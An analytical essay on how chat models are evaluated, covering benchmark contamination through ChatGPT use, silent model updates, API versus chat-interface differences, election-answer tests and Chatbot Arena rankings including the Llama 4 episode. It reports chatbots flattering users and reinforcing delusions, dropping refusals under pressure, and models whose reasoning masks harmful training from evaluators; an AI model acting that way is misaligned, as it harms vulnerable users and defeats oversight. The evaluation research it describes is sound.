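Kung and colleagues chose questions newer than ChatGPT's training data, and their spot-checks on Google found no earlier copies. This was a good precaution against data contamination, in which a model has already seen the test during training. But after they had typed the questions into the website, the next researchers to use them could not be as confident that the questions were new to the model.

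Benchmark questions could enter ChatGPT's training data through ordinary product development. A researcher pastes the questions into ChatGPT, along with an instruction on how to answer them. OpenAI keeps the conversations, and its policy at the time allowed it to train on what people typed into its consumer products. If it selects some of these conversations, its contractors may rank several answers to a benchmark question or write a good one, which can supply the correct answer even if the researcher never did. When somebody else later runs the same benchmark on an updated model, the model scores higher on those questions, although it may be no better at similar questions that weren't in its training data.

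Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues call this indirect data leaking in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024). They argue that developers would struggle to filter out the leaked data, because researchers surround the questions with instructions, cut them short or alter them to test the model's robustness, so the text no longer matches the published benchmark. The leak is worst when researchers include correct answers, either as worked examples or so that ChatGPT can grade another system.

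Benchmark questions submitted as prompts could plausibly enter OpenAI's training data, since the company had trained InstructGPT partly on prompts from its API customers. No one outside the company knows how often this has happened.

Aiyappa and colleagues looked for signs of it in stance detection by repeating the test that Zhang, Ding and Jing had run in December, which used tweets about Hillary Clinton, feminism and abortion. The score combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100. The average score across the three topics was about 70 in the original test, 79 for the 30 January version and 72 for the 13 February version.

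The rise after exposure is consistent with contamination but is weak evidence for it. Most of the gain disappeared within two weeks. On P-Stance, another set of political tweets from the original test, the February version scored only 0.3 points above the December result, though those tweets had also been exposed. In January, Aiyappa and colleagues put many tweets through a single chat, so earlier tweets could have affected later answers, whereas in February they started a new chat for each tweet. The January model may also simply have been better. The researchers acknowledged that their result could neither prove nor disprove a leak, and their main point was that outsiders could not rule one out.

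OpenAI or an independent auditor could settle the question by searching the company's training records for the exposed items. Other methods are weaker. Some benchmarks contain a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters. If a model assigns this string an unusually high probability, it has probably trained on the benchmark's files. But this method would miss most contamination through use, because a researcher who pastes in only the questions leaves out the canary string.

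Testers can also give a model the first half of a benchmark question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, though it may have seen it on the web. A failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because, as Balloccu and colleagues point out, some products block output that closely matches their training data, and training on a question can improve a model's score without the model memorising it.

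An experiment could separate leaks of test questions through use of ChatGPT from leaks through the web. Researchers could write 2,000 new questions, submit a random half through the consumer website and keep the other half private. After the next update, they would test the new model on both halves through the API, because OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it does not train on API data. If the model did clearly better on the submitted half, the most plausible explanation would be that it was trained on those conversations. If it did equally well on both, that would show only that submitting these questions had no measurable effect.

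### What the papers exposed, and how they compared models

To measure the exposure, Balloccu and colleagues searched research databases and conference proceedings for work that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, between late November 2022 and early October 2023. They found 255 papers and kept 212, dropping opinion pieces and others without a real evaluation. Of the 212, 70 had passed peer review.

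In 90 papers, or about 42%, the researchers had used the web interface, so OpenAI's policy allowed the company to train on their material. Together these papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. For 142 datasets, they exposed more than 95% of the portion used. These include the test sets of SAMSum, which Qin and colleagues had used for summaries, and SemEval 2016 Task 6, the source of the tweets about Clinton, feminism and abortion. Some researchers had also written new exam questions and never published them, so OpenAI may have been the only other organisation with a copy.

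The total of 4.7 million is quite uncertain, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset if it didn't mention sampling. At 40 questions an hour, one account would need more than 13 years to enter 4.7 million samples. Ninety teams with unofficial automation tools could go much faster, but some of them probably tested fewer items than Balloccu and colleagues assumed. About 94% of the samples came from datasets that the review treated as wholes, and 5.6%, or roughly 264,000, came from portions labelled as test or development sets. The total could also be too low, because the review could not count unpublished experiments and left out data sent through OpenAI's API before March 2023, when the company's policy still allowed training on it.

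The review's findings on the quality of the comparisons depend less on such assumptions. In 101 of the 212 papers, the researchers did not compare ChatGPT with any open model or older method. In another 88, they made a comparison but used different amounts of data, typically a small sample for ChatGPT and the full benchmark for the other systems. In the remaining 23 papers, about 11%, they compared the systems using equal amounts of data.

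Many of the samples had only 10 to 50 examples. Balloccu and colleagues calculated that with ten examples per model, a difference would have to exceed 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. That figure is too low. If one model gets eight out of ten right and the other gets three, the difference is 50 points, but it misses the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

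The work would often be hard to reproduce as well. The researchers gave their prompts in 91% of papers, but provided a working repository of code or data in only 53%. They stated which version of the model they had tested, or when they had tested it, in just 62 papers (29%). Without this information, a later team that gets a different score can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or OpenAI changed the model.

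### Whether to use closed models as baselines

Balloccu and colleagues concluded that researchers should avoid closed models where they can. Researchers compare new methods against a baseline, so it needs to stay fixed and open to inspection, but OpenAI could change ChatGPT or withdraw a version at any time. If a new method scores lower than ChatGPT on a benchmark, researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT is better at the task or was trained on the questions. Balloccu and colleagues also objected that research done only on closed models mainly benefits the companies selling them. *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (2024) also treats the closed model and its possible training on benchmarks as a key challenge for evaluation.

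The argument for evaluating these products anyway is that people use them, whether or not they make good baselines. Aiyappa and colleagues had doubts about the scores but thought it important to measure ChatGPT on specific tasks, because it had more than 100 million users and OpenAI's internal tests did not cover every field. A medical school that wants to know what its students are getting from ChatGPT, for example, will learn little from tests of an open model they don't use.

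Both arguments seem right to me, because they concern different claims. "ChatGPT gave these answers to these questions in January 2023" is a finding about a product, and it can be valuable even if nobody can repeat the test. "Our method is better than the state of the art" requires a comparison that others can check. Many early papers went from the first kind of claim to the second without the evidence for it. Open models are only a partial solution. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of downloadable weights, but they can't tell from the weights what text the developer trained on.

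Some of these practices have improved. Researchers largely moved from the website to the API after March 2023, although many still used the website that September, partly because it was free. Users can opt out of having OpenAI train on their conversations, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any team they reviewed had done so. Some newer benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveCodeBench, for instance, collects recent programming problems so that testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. But the leading developers still don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't rule out contamination on older benchmarks.

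Multi-turn tests have spread more slowly. As late as May 2025, *MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluations of reasoning still focused mainly on single turns. Its 3,600 problems require a model to interact with its environment over several turns. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) gives models a limited budget of turns in logic, maths, web page design, poker and a game of trust, and measures how well they obtain the information they need. Such tasks are much closer to dialogue than choosing the next line of somebody else's conversation, although a logic puzzle has clearer rules than a conversation with a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

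## What exactly a study has tested: silent updates and different interfaces, 2023 to 2026

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its launch in March, although OpenAI denied having degraded it. OpenAI's API offered dated snapshots of its models, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou could check for changes. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), they sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using the default system prompt and a setting that kept random variation in the answers low.

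### The dispute over prime numbers

One task in the revised version of their paper was to say whether a number is prime. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the prompt asked the model to think step by step. GPT-4 got 84.0% right in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

GPT-4's replies had also shrunk, from an average of 638 characters to about 4. Asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version worked through four steps and correctly concluded that it is. The June version just replied "No". It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, but only half were, so it scored about 50%. When Chen and colleagues removed the request to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. The request had raised the score by 24 points in March and by almost nothing in June, because the June version did not follow it.

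The results were similar for "happy numbers". A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10 and then to 1 + 0 = 1. GPT-4's accuracy at counting the happy numbers in a short range fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average reply fell from about 2,160 characters to 10. But the June version did better on questions that require several linked facts.

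The first version of the paper had shown a much larger drop. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a test containing only primes can't distinguish a model that checks numbers from one that always guesses "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers instead, each the product of two primes and with no factor below 30, so that the last digit wouldn't reveal that a number was composite. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

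The table gives the scores that three simple ways of answering would earn on each set of numbers.

| How the model answers | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 random composites | 500 composites with no factor below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| "Composite" if the number is even or ends in 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 84% | 0% |

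If a model switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", it would seem to lose all its ability on the primes, stay the same on the mixed set and become perfect on the composites.

In their revision, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. This fixed the original flaw, but about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that looked only at the last digit would therefore score about 84%, which is what GPT-4 scored in March. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its replies and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. But Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to replies that list every candidate divisor and then state, without any division, that none works. The 84% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could test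 whether a number is prime.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that the paper's readers had confused capability with behaviour. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. They argued that models acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly and can bring out or suppress what the model has already learned. A released model's capabilities should therefore stay roughly the same while its behaviour varies.

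This division is less tidy than it was, since developers now also improve maths skills after pretraining by rewarding correct answers, but it still provides a useful standard of proof. To show that a model has lost an ability, a researcher has to try several reasonable prompts and find that none works. Chen and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 stopped following one common instruction, a result Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced, but poor evidence that it had become worse at maths.

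The coding test raised a similar issue. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add text around its code, and the test counted these replies as failures because they would not run as written. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that this penalised an attempt to be helpful and that the first version of the paper never checked whether the code was correct. A person could copy out the code, but a company whose software runs each reply automatically would find that its product had stopped working, even if a different prompt might fix it. Willison (2023), a programmer, doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He suggested that the lack of release notes mattered more, since nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "undocumented and mysterious ways".

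### Dating a change from outside

Comparing two snapshots of a model can show that it changed, but not when, or whether it changed all at once. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead sent GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 questions three times a day from 5 March 2023, through an endpoint that OpenAI kept moving to newer versions. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations a five-year-old could follow. The daily score was the share of words in the model's answers that also appeared in human reference answers. It averaged 0.282 until 23 March, about 0.296 from then until late June, and 0.246 after that.

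To find out whether such steps were larger than the ordinary variation from day to day, Tu and colleagues calculated a z-score for each pair of neighbouring periods:

$$z = \frac{\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the daily scores in a period, $s$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of days. If the model had not changed, a value beyond 2.58 in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. The value was 17 for the step on 24 March and −142 for the one on 28 June. As a check, Tu and colleagues split each of the two long stable periods in half and compared the halves, obtaining −1.0 and 0.2. GPT-3.5 had therefore changed in two jumps. An evaluation from April would probably still have applied in early June, but not necessarily in July.

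A z-score of −142 means that the change was almost certainly real, but not necessarily large or bad. An answer that shares fewer words with a reference answer may be worse or merely different. Tu and colleagues' monthly tests show that an update can affect some tasks much more than others. Between March and April, GPT-3.5's score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, fell from 58.1 to 48.2. A developer or researcher who tested only school maths problems would have missed this drop, because accuracy on those barely moved, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

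### The API and the chat interface

Chen and colleagues sent their questions through the API, as did Tu and colleagues, but most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface on its website or app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT behaves the same way in the API and the chat interface. They studied conversations in which the user was drifting towards delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, a danger that many news reports had described in the summer of 2025.

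They adapted SpiralBench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, who also worked on the new study. SpiralBench has 30 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracy theories, AI consciousness and the beginnings of mania. In one, the user claims that elevators keep stopping on the floor they have in mind and asks for a plan to make the most of this "alignment". Kimi K2, an open language model, then plays the user for 20 turns, with instructions to be a trusting "seeker" who can be led into delusional thinking but doesn't start it. GPT-5 grades each reply of the model under test on nine behaviours. Because the simulated user reacts to each reply, the test can detect a model that responds sensibly at first but later goes along with delusional thinking.

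Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the openings once with ChatGPT-4o and once with ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat interface, which produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. For the chat interface, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand, using temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. For the API, the researchers chose endpoints that OpenAI provides for the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation describes the ChatGPT-5 endpoint as pointing to the snapshot "currently used in ChatGPT", so there was good reason to expect similar results from the two interfaces.

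Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply. They looked for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer topic and suggesting outside help). Each instance got a strength from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several. The main measure is the average total strength per reply,

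$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{c,t}$$

where $C$ is the number of conversations (14 for each model and interface), $T$ the number of turns (20) and $s_{c,t}$ the total strength in turn $t$ of conversation $c$. A reply with mild flattery and strong support for a delusion, for example, adds 1 + 3 = 4 to the negative total. The table gives averages of the two human graders' scores, with standard errors in brackets.

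| Average strength per reply | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours | Reinforcing delusions | Sycophancy | Suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 6.59 (0.84) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| 4o, chat interface | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 3.57 (0.71) | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| 5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.02 (0.40) | 0.77 (0.26) | 1.50 (0.44) |
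| 5, chat interface | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 1.06 (0.25) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.85 (0.27) |

ChatGPT-4o's negative score was 1.7 times as high through the API as in the chat interface, a gap that Kirgis and colleagues call nearly twofold. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse in the chat interface on both totals. Kirgis and colleagues treat this reversal as notable, but the difference in negative behaviour is only 0.31, well under one standard error. The difference in positive behaviour is larger but falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold. I think the interface mattered for ChatGPT-4o, but the study was too small to show whether it mattered for ChatGPT-5.

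The interface also affects how much progress OpenAI seems to have made. 4o's negative score was 6.5 times ChatGPT-5's through the API, but 3.3 times in the chat interface. An evaluator who used only the API would have correctly found an improvement, but made it look about twice as large as it was for users in these conversations.

The results also changed over the course of a conversation. In the chat interface, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often towards the end, when the simulated user had spent longer on the delusion. One research assistant noted that 4o recommended professional help early in a conversation and then, around the seventh turn, "started to escalate rapidly". The gap between 4o's two interfaces closed after about 15 turns, so a five-turn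 test would have overstated how much they differ in longer conversations.

### How far to trust the comparison

The 1,120 replies come from just 14 conversations per model and interface, and replies within one conversation depend on each other. An early remark by either side can change the next 19 turns. Repeating each opening ten times would show how much of the difference between two conversations is due to chance, but this would have taken a lot of work because the messages were pasted by hand.

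The human graders agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores for individual replies was 0.52 for the positive and negative totals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.68 for suggesting outside help but only 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice. Graders often noticed the same passage but labelled it differently, for instance as harmful advice or as reinforcing a delusion, so the totals are more reliable than the separate scores. The assistants who pasted messages into ChatGPT also graded its replies, so they knew which model they were judging and may have had expectations about it. But GPT-5's grades supported the same main results, which is some evidence that the graders' expectations don't explain them.

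Kimi K2 is a less certain stand-in for real users, because Kirgis and colleagues did not calibrate it against real conversations and a different simulated user can change the ranking of models. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on SpiralBench but quite well with other simulated users, and concluded that it was susceptible to that particular persona. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats, which excluded ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. They suspect that this memory makes delusions worse, so their chat condition, though closer to ordinary use than the API, left out something that could matter for the people most at risk.

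The study can't identify the cause of 4o's gap. The chat interface may have used a different system prompt, different filters or slightly different weights. OpenAI had also said it might pass sensitive conversations from 4o to another model, and nothing indicated that this happened through the API. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but a researcher who wants to correct API results for the difference would need to know it.

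Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with the original SpiralBench results from mid-August, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October the balance was reversed by a similar factor, although the endpoint's name was the same. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to a difference in how the two teams ran the test. OpenAI had probably pointed the ChatGPT-5 endpoint at a new version.

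The researchers concluded that work on safety benchmarks is practically wasted if a model can change this much without a new name. That seems too strong, because only repeating a benchmark exposed the reversal. But an undated score for that endpoint would be nearly useless, because readers would not know which of two opposite results still applied.

### An argument about election answers

A similar dispute became public just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. Its founder announced the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers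 about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On these questions, about a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The American broadcaster NPR reported the findings on 2 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had done part of their research through an API. The testers answered that they had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses internally and found them comparable.

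Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since changes to the instructions in Claude's apps don't reach the API, and the company had recently updated those instructions to improve how Claude responds to requests for voting advice. But one of Claude's reported errors was giving Michigan registration deadlines later than the real ones, and an instruction about recommending candidates would not obviously prevent that. The testers' comparison is the right one to make, but its value depends on the number of questions. If Claude were wrong a third of the time through the API and a fifth of the time on the web, the testers would need about 170 questions through each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. They would also have to ask through both on the same day, because the model and the information it finds online can change.

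Testing consumer products directly avoids this argument but limits the number of answers researchers can collect. States United's *AI and Elections* is based on 402 responses from January and February 2026, a sample less than 1% of the size of Gardner's. The responses came from a free ChatGPT account, a private Google session and a Google account with a history of reading election-sceptic material. The Google account added personalisation, which a clean API request leaves out.

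NPR asked five chatbots for voting advice while posing as voters with different political views. All five declined at first to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, usually once the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), based on 250,000 conversations from one week, reports that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. The failure is therefore rare in everyday use, but that does not excuse how easily the chatbots abandoned their refusals.

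### Telling drift from ordinary variation

Chat models give varying answers even when nobody has updated them, so some difference between two tests is normal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a study that finds a rise in bad answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 questions in each test, that is a rise from 4 bad answers to 9, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is a rise from 40 to 90, and chance is a very poor explanation.

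Kaplan borrows his remedy from laboratory measurement. The evaluator first tests the same model twice, where the true difference is zero, to see how much apparent change is noise. Chen and colleagues published a similar check in 2023. When they asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, whereas 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June.

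The evaluator then produces a change of known strength and checks that the test detects it. Kaplan trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He asked questions such as whether the model would accept being stopped or would take resources it didn't need. For each of these two tendencies he wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each, making 180 prompts. He treated these as only 30 independent questions because answers to paraphrases tend to agree, so counting all 180 as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

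The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge that graded them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. In a preliminary run, the average score across seven tendencies did not change even though two of them had clearly shifted. An evaluator who tracks only an overall safety score could miss such shifts.

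Kaplan also asks evaluators who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 500 questions wrong in March and 50 of another 500 wrong in June. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3.7 to +3.7 percentage points, so the evaluator can rule out a ten-point rise in the error rate but not a two-point rise.

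Most surprisingly, Kaplan found that when Qwen reasoned in text before answering, its answers looked no worse after training on three-quarters harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone. They looked worse only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Readings of the model's internal activity had shown the shift in both cases, but outside evaluators can't take such readings from a closed model. They can at least test it at several reasoning settings and report which ones they used. This matters for products such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI shortened a model's reasoning time in January 2026 without changing the model's name.

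Kaplan's experiments used small models that he had altered on purpose, so they don't show how well the method would detect an ordinary update to a large commercial chatbot. An outsider can repeat a test on the same day to measure the noise, but can't retrain a closed model to produce a change of known strength. The evaluator also needs a baseline from before the update, and so has to start recording the model's answers before there is any reason to suspect a change.

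## Ranking chat models by public votes, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chat models by public vote. Visitors pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that existing benchmarks were not enough. Most used closed questions with fixed answers, which are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. Because the questions never changed, they could also leak into training data. And many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no correct answer to mark against.

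Amazon had already collected ratings from live users for the Alexa Prize, but it asked them to score one socialbot from 1 to 5. Chiang and colleagues expected thousands of strangers to apply such a scale inconsistently, so they asked only which of two answers was better.

### From a prompt to a rating

The visitor can type any prompt, and the site shows two models' answers side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can send both models further messages before voting. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a vote can favour either answer, declare a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't easily sway it. The organisers also filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer by name.

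By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models in Chatbot Arena. Their conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least 70% had only one. The Arena used live people and fresh questions, but it mostly tested single answers, much like the early studies of ChatGPT.

To turn votes into ratings, the organisers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also underlies rankings in sports and online games. On the usual scale, the probability that model A wins a vote against model B is

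$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. If A has 1300 points and B has 1200, the formula gives $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. Only differences matter, so adding 500 points to every model would change nothing. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together.

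Counting wins alone would favour models that faced weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this and can also compare models that have never met. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the formula predicts A would win 76% against C. This prediction can fail if, for instance, C specialises in programming and B's voters mostly wanted poems.

A rating based on few votes is imprecise. For a model that meets opponents of equal strength whose ratings are already well known, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

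$$\pm\frac{680}{\sqrt{n}}\ \text{points}$$

where $n$ is the number of votes. With 1,000 votes that is about ±22 points, and with 8,000, the average per model in January 2024, about ±8. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

Chiang and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty by setting a model's rank to one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Suppose A has 1300 ± 10 points, B has 1290 ± 8 and C has 1275 ± 6. A and B share first place because their intervals overlap, while C comes third because its upper limit, 1281, is below both of the others' lower limits. With high probability, this rule ranks no model below its true rank, but it can rank some too high, especially those with wide intervals.

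### Who votes and what they reward

Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But the voters are volunteers whose interests don't represent those of all chatbot users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, noted that its users are disproportionately software developers and like puzzles and maths problems. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so users could not paste in a long report to ask about it.

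The voters have changed as well. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian could gain points even if its weights stayed the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have also risen. This would mostly not show in the ratings, because a voter who finds both answers mediocre can still prefer one of them.

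*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) lists dishonest votes as another risk, alongside selective disclosure by developers. Early on, the organisers compared each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagged people whose choices were very unlikely given those votes. This check is better at catching someone who always votes for an unpopular model than someone who votes dishonestly only when two models are closely matched.

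Honest voters may also prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out, as OpenAI's trainers did when they ranked answers for ChatGPT. The site's "style control" tries to correct for this by adding the differences in length and formatting to the calculation. For length alone, the idea is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B+\gamma d)/400}}$$

where $d$ measures how much longer A's answer is and $\gamma$ is the advantage, in rating points, of each unit of extra length. The organisers estimate $\gamma$ from the votes at the same time as the ratings. Suppose A writes longer answers and wins 57% of its votes against B, which would normally put it 49 points ahead. If the votes as a whole suggest that this much extra length is worth 49 points, the two models get equal ratings.

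Style control does not distinguish padding from useful detail. If voters preferred a model's longer answers because they explained more, it penalises the model for being helpful. It also does not correct for anything the organisers did not measure, so a developer could still gain votes with, say, a warmer tone.

### The Llama 4 ranking

By 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment partly by the leaderboard's scores, according to Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, as the site was then called, for "an experimental chat version". This was a different model from the one people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*,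 Meta had described the ranked version as optimised for conversationality.

The experimental version of Llama 4 came second on the leaderboard, and fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the organisers added the downloadable version a few days later, it came 32nd. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version by only three places, so those features probably explain just part of the gap. The rest may have come from tone, or from training that suited these voters in some other way.

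The organisers published more than 2,000 battles, or votes between two models, involving the experimental version so people could judge for themselves. Its answers were consistently longer and had more formatting and emoticons. The organisers wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and promised to tighten their rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many different versions.

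Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article, called the results fake. That is too strong, because real people had voted for a real model and Meta had said in its announcement that the version was experimental. The rules also did not expressly forbid customised versions, as heise online pointed out. But the disclosure was easy to miss, and Meta did not tell readers that the score was no guide to the model they were downloading.

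The low rank of the standard version is also a poor measure of its abilities. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranked it 15th of 101 models on an index of capability benchmarks when it was released. The two lists cover different models, so their ranks are not directly comparable. But LMArena also ranked the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used Anthropic model, and The Decoder noted that many of the score differences were marginal.

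### Private tests and the luckiest score

Later that month, Singh and colleagues accused the organisers of letting a few companies choose which of their scores to publish. Singh's team had combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledged that their experience of submitting those models had prompted the study.

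Researchers collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025 and identified models that companies were testing under codenames. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4 and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10. A company could test many variants, see their ratings privately and release only its favourite.

Picking the highest-rated of several variants makes its rating too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equal variants, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected value of the highest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest-rated variant will score about 15 points too high on average.

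The table shows how this overstatement depends on the number of variants and votes, under the same assumptions as the confidence intervals above.

| Equal variants tested | Expected overstatement with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the site itself. They submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different codenames, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had performed about equally in their internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

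The organisers, now a company called Arena, objected that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. This is correct, since a gap of about 12 points would be typical for two identical models with intervals of that width. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because Singh and colleagues had submitted identical models to show that a company could benefit from ordinary statistical noise.

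Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, but their paper summarizes it inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed and were unrelated to its actual votes. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives a gain of 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good.

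Because real variants differ, a company that tests several also gains by picking a better one. Arena argued that helping developers find their best models is good. This is reasonable if the aim is to please voters and the company releases the model it tested. The argument is weaker if voters' preferences are a poor guide to quality, because testing 27 variants also helps a company find the one that best exploits those preferences.

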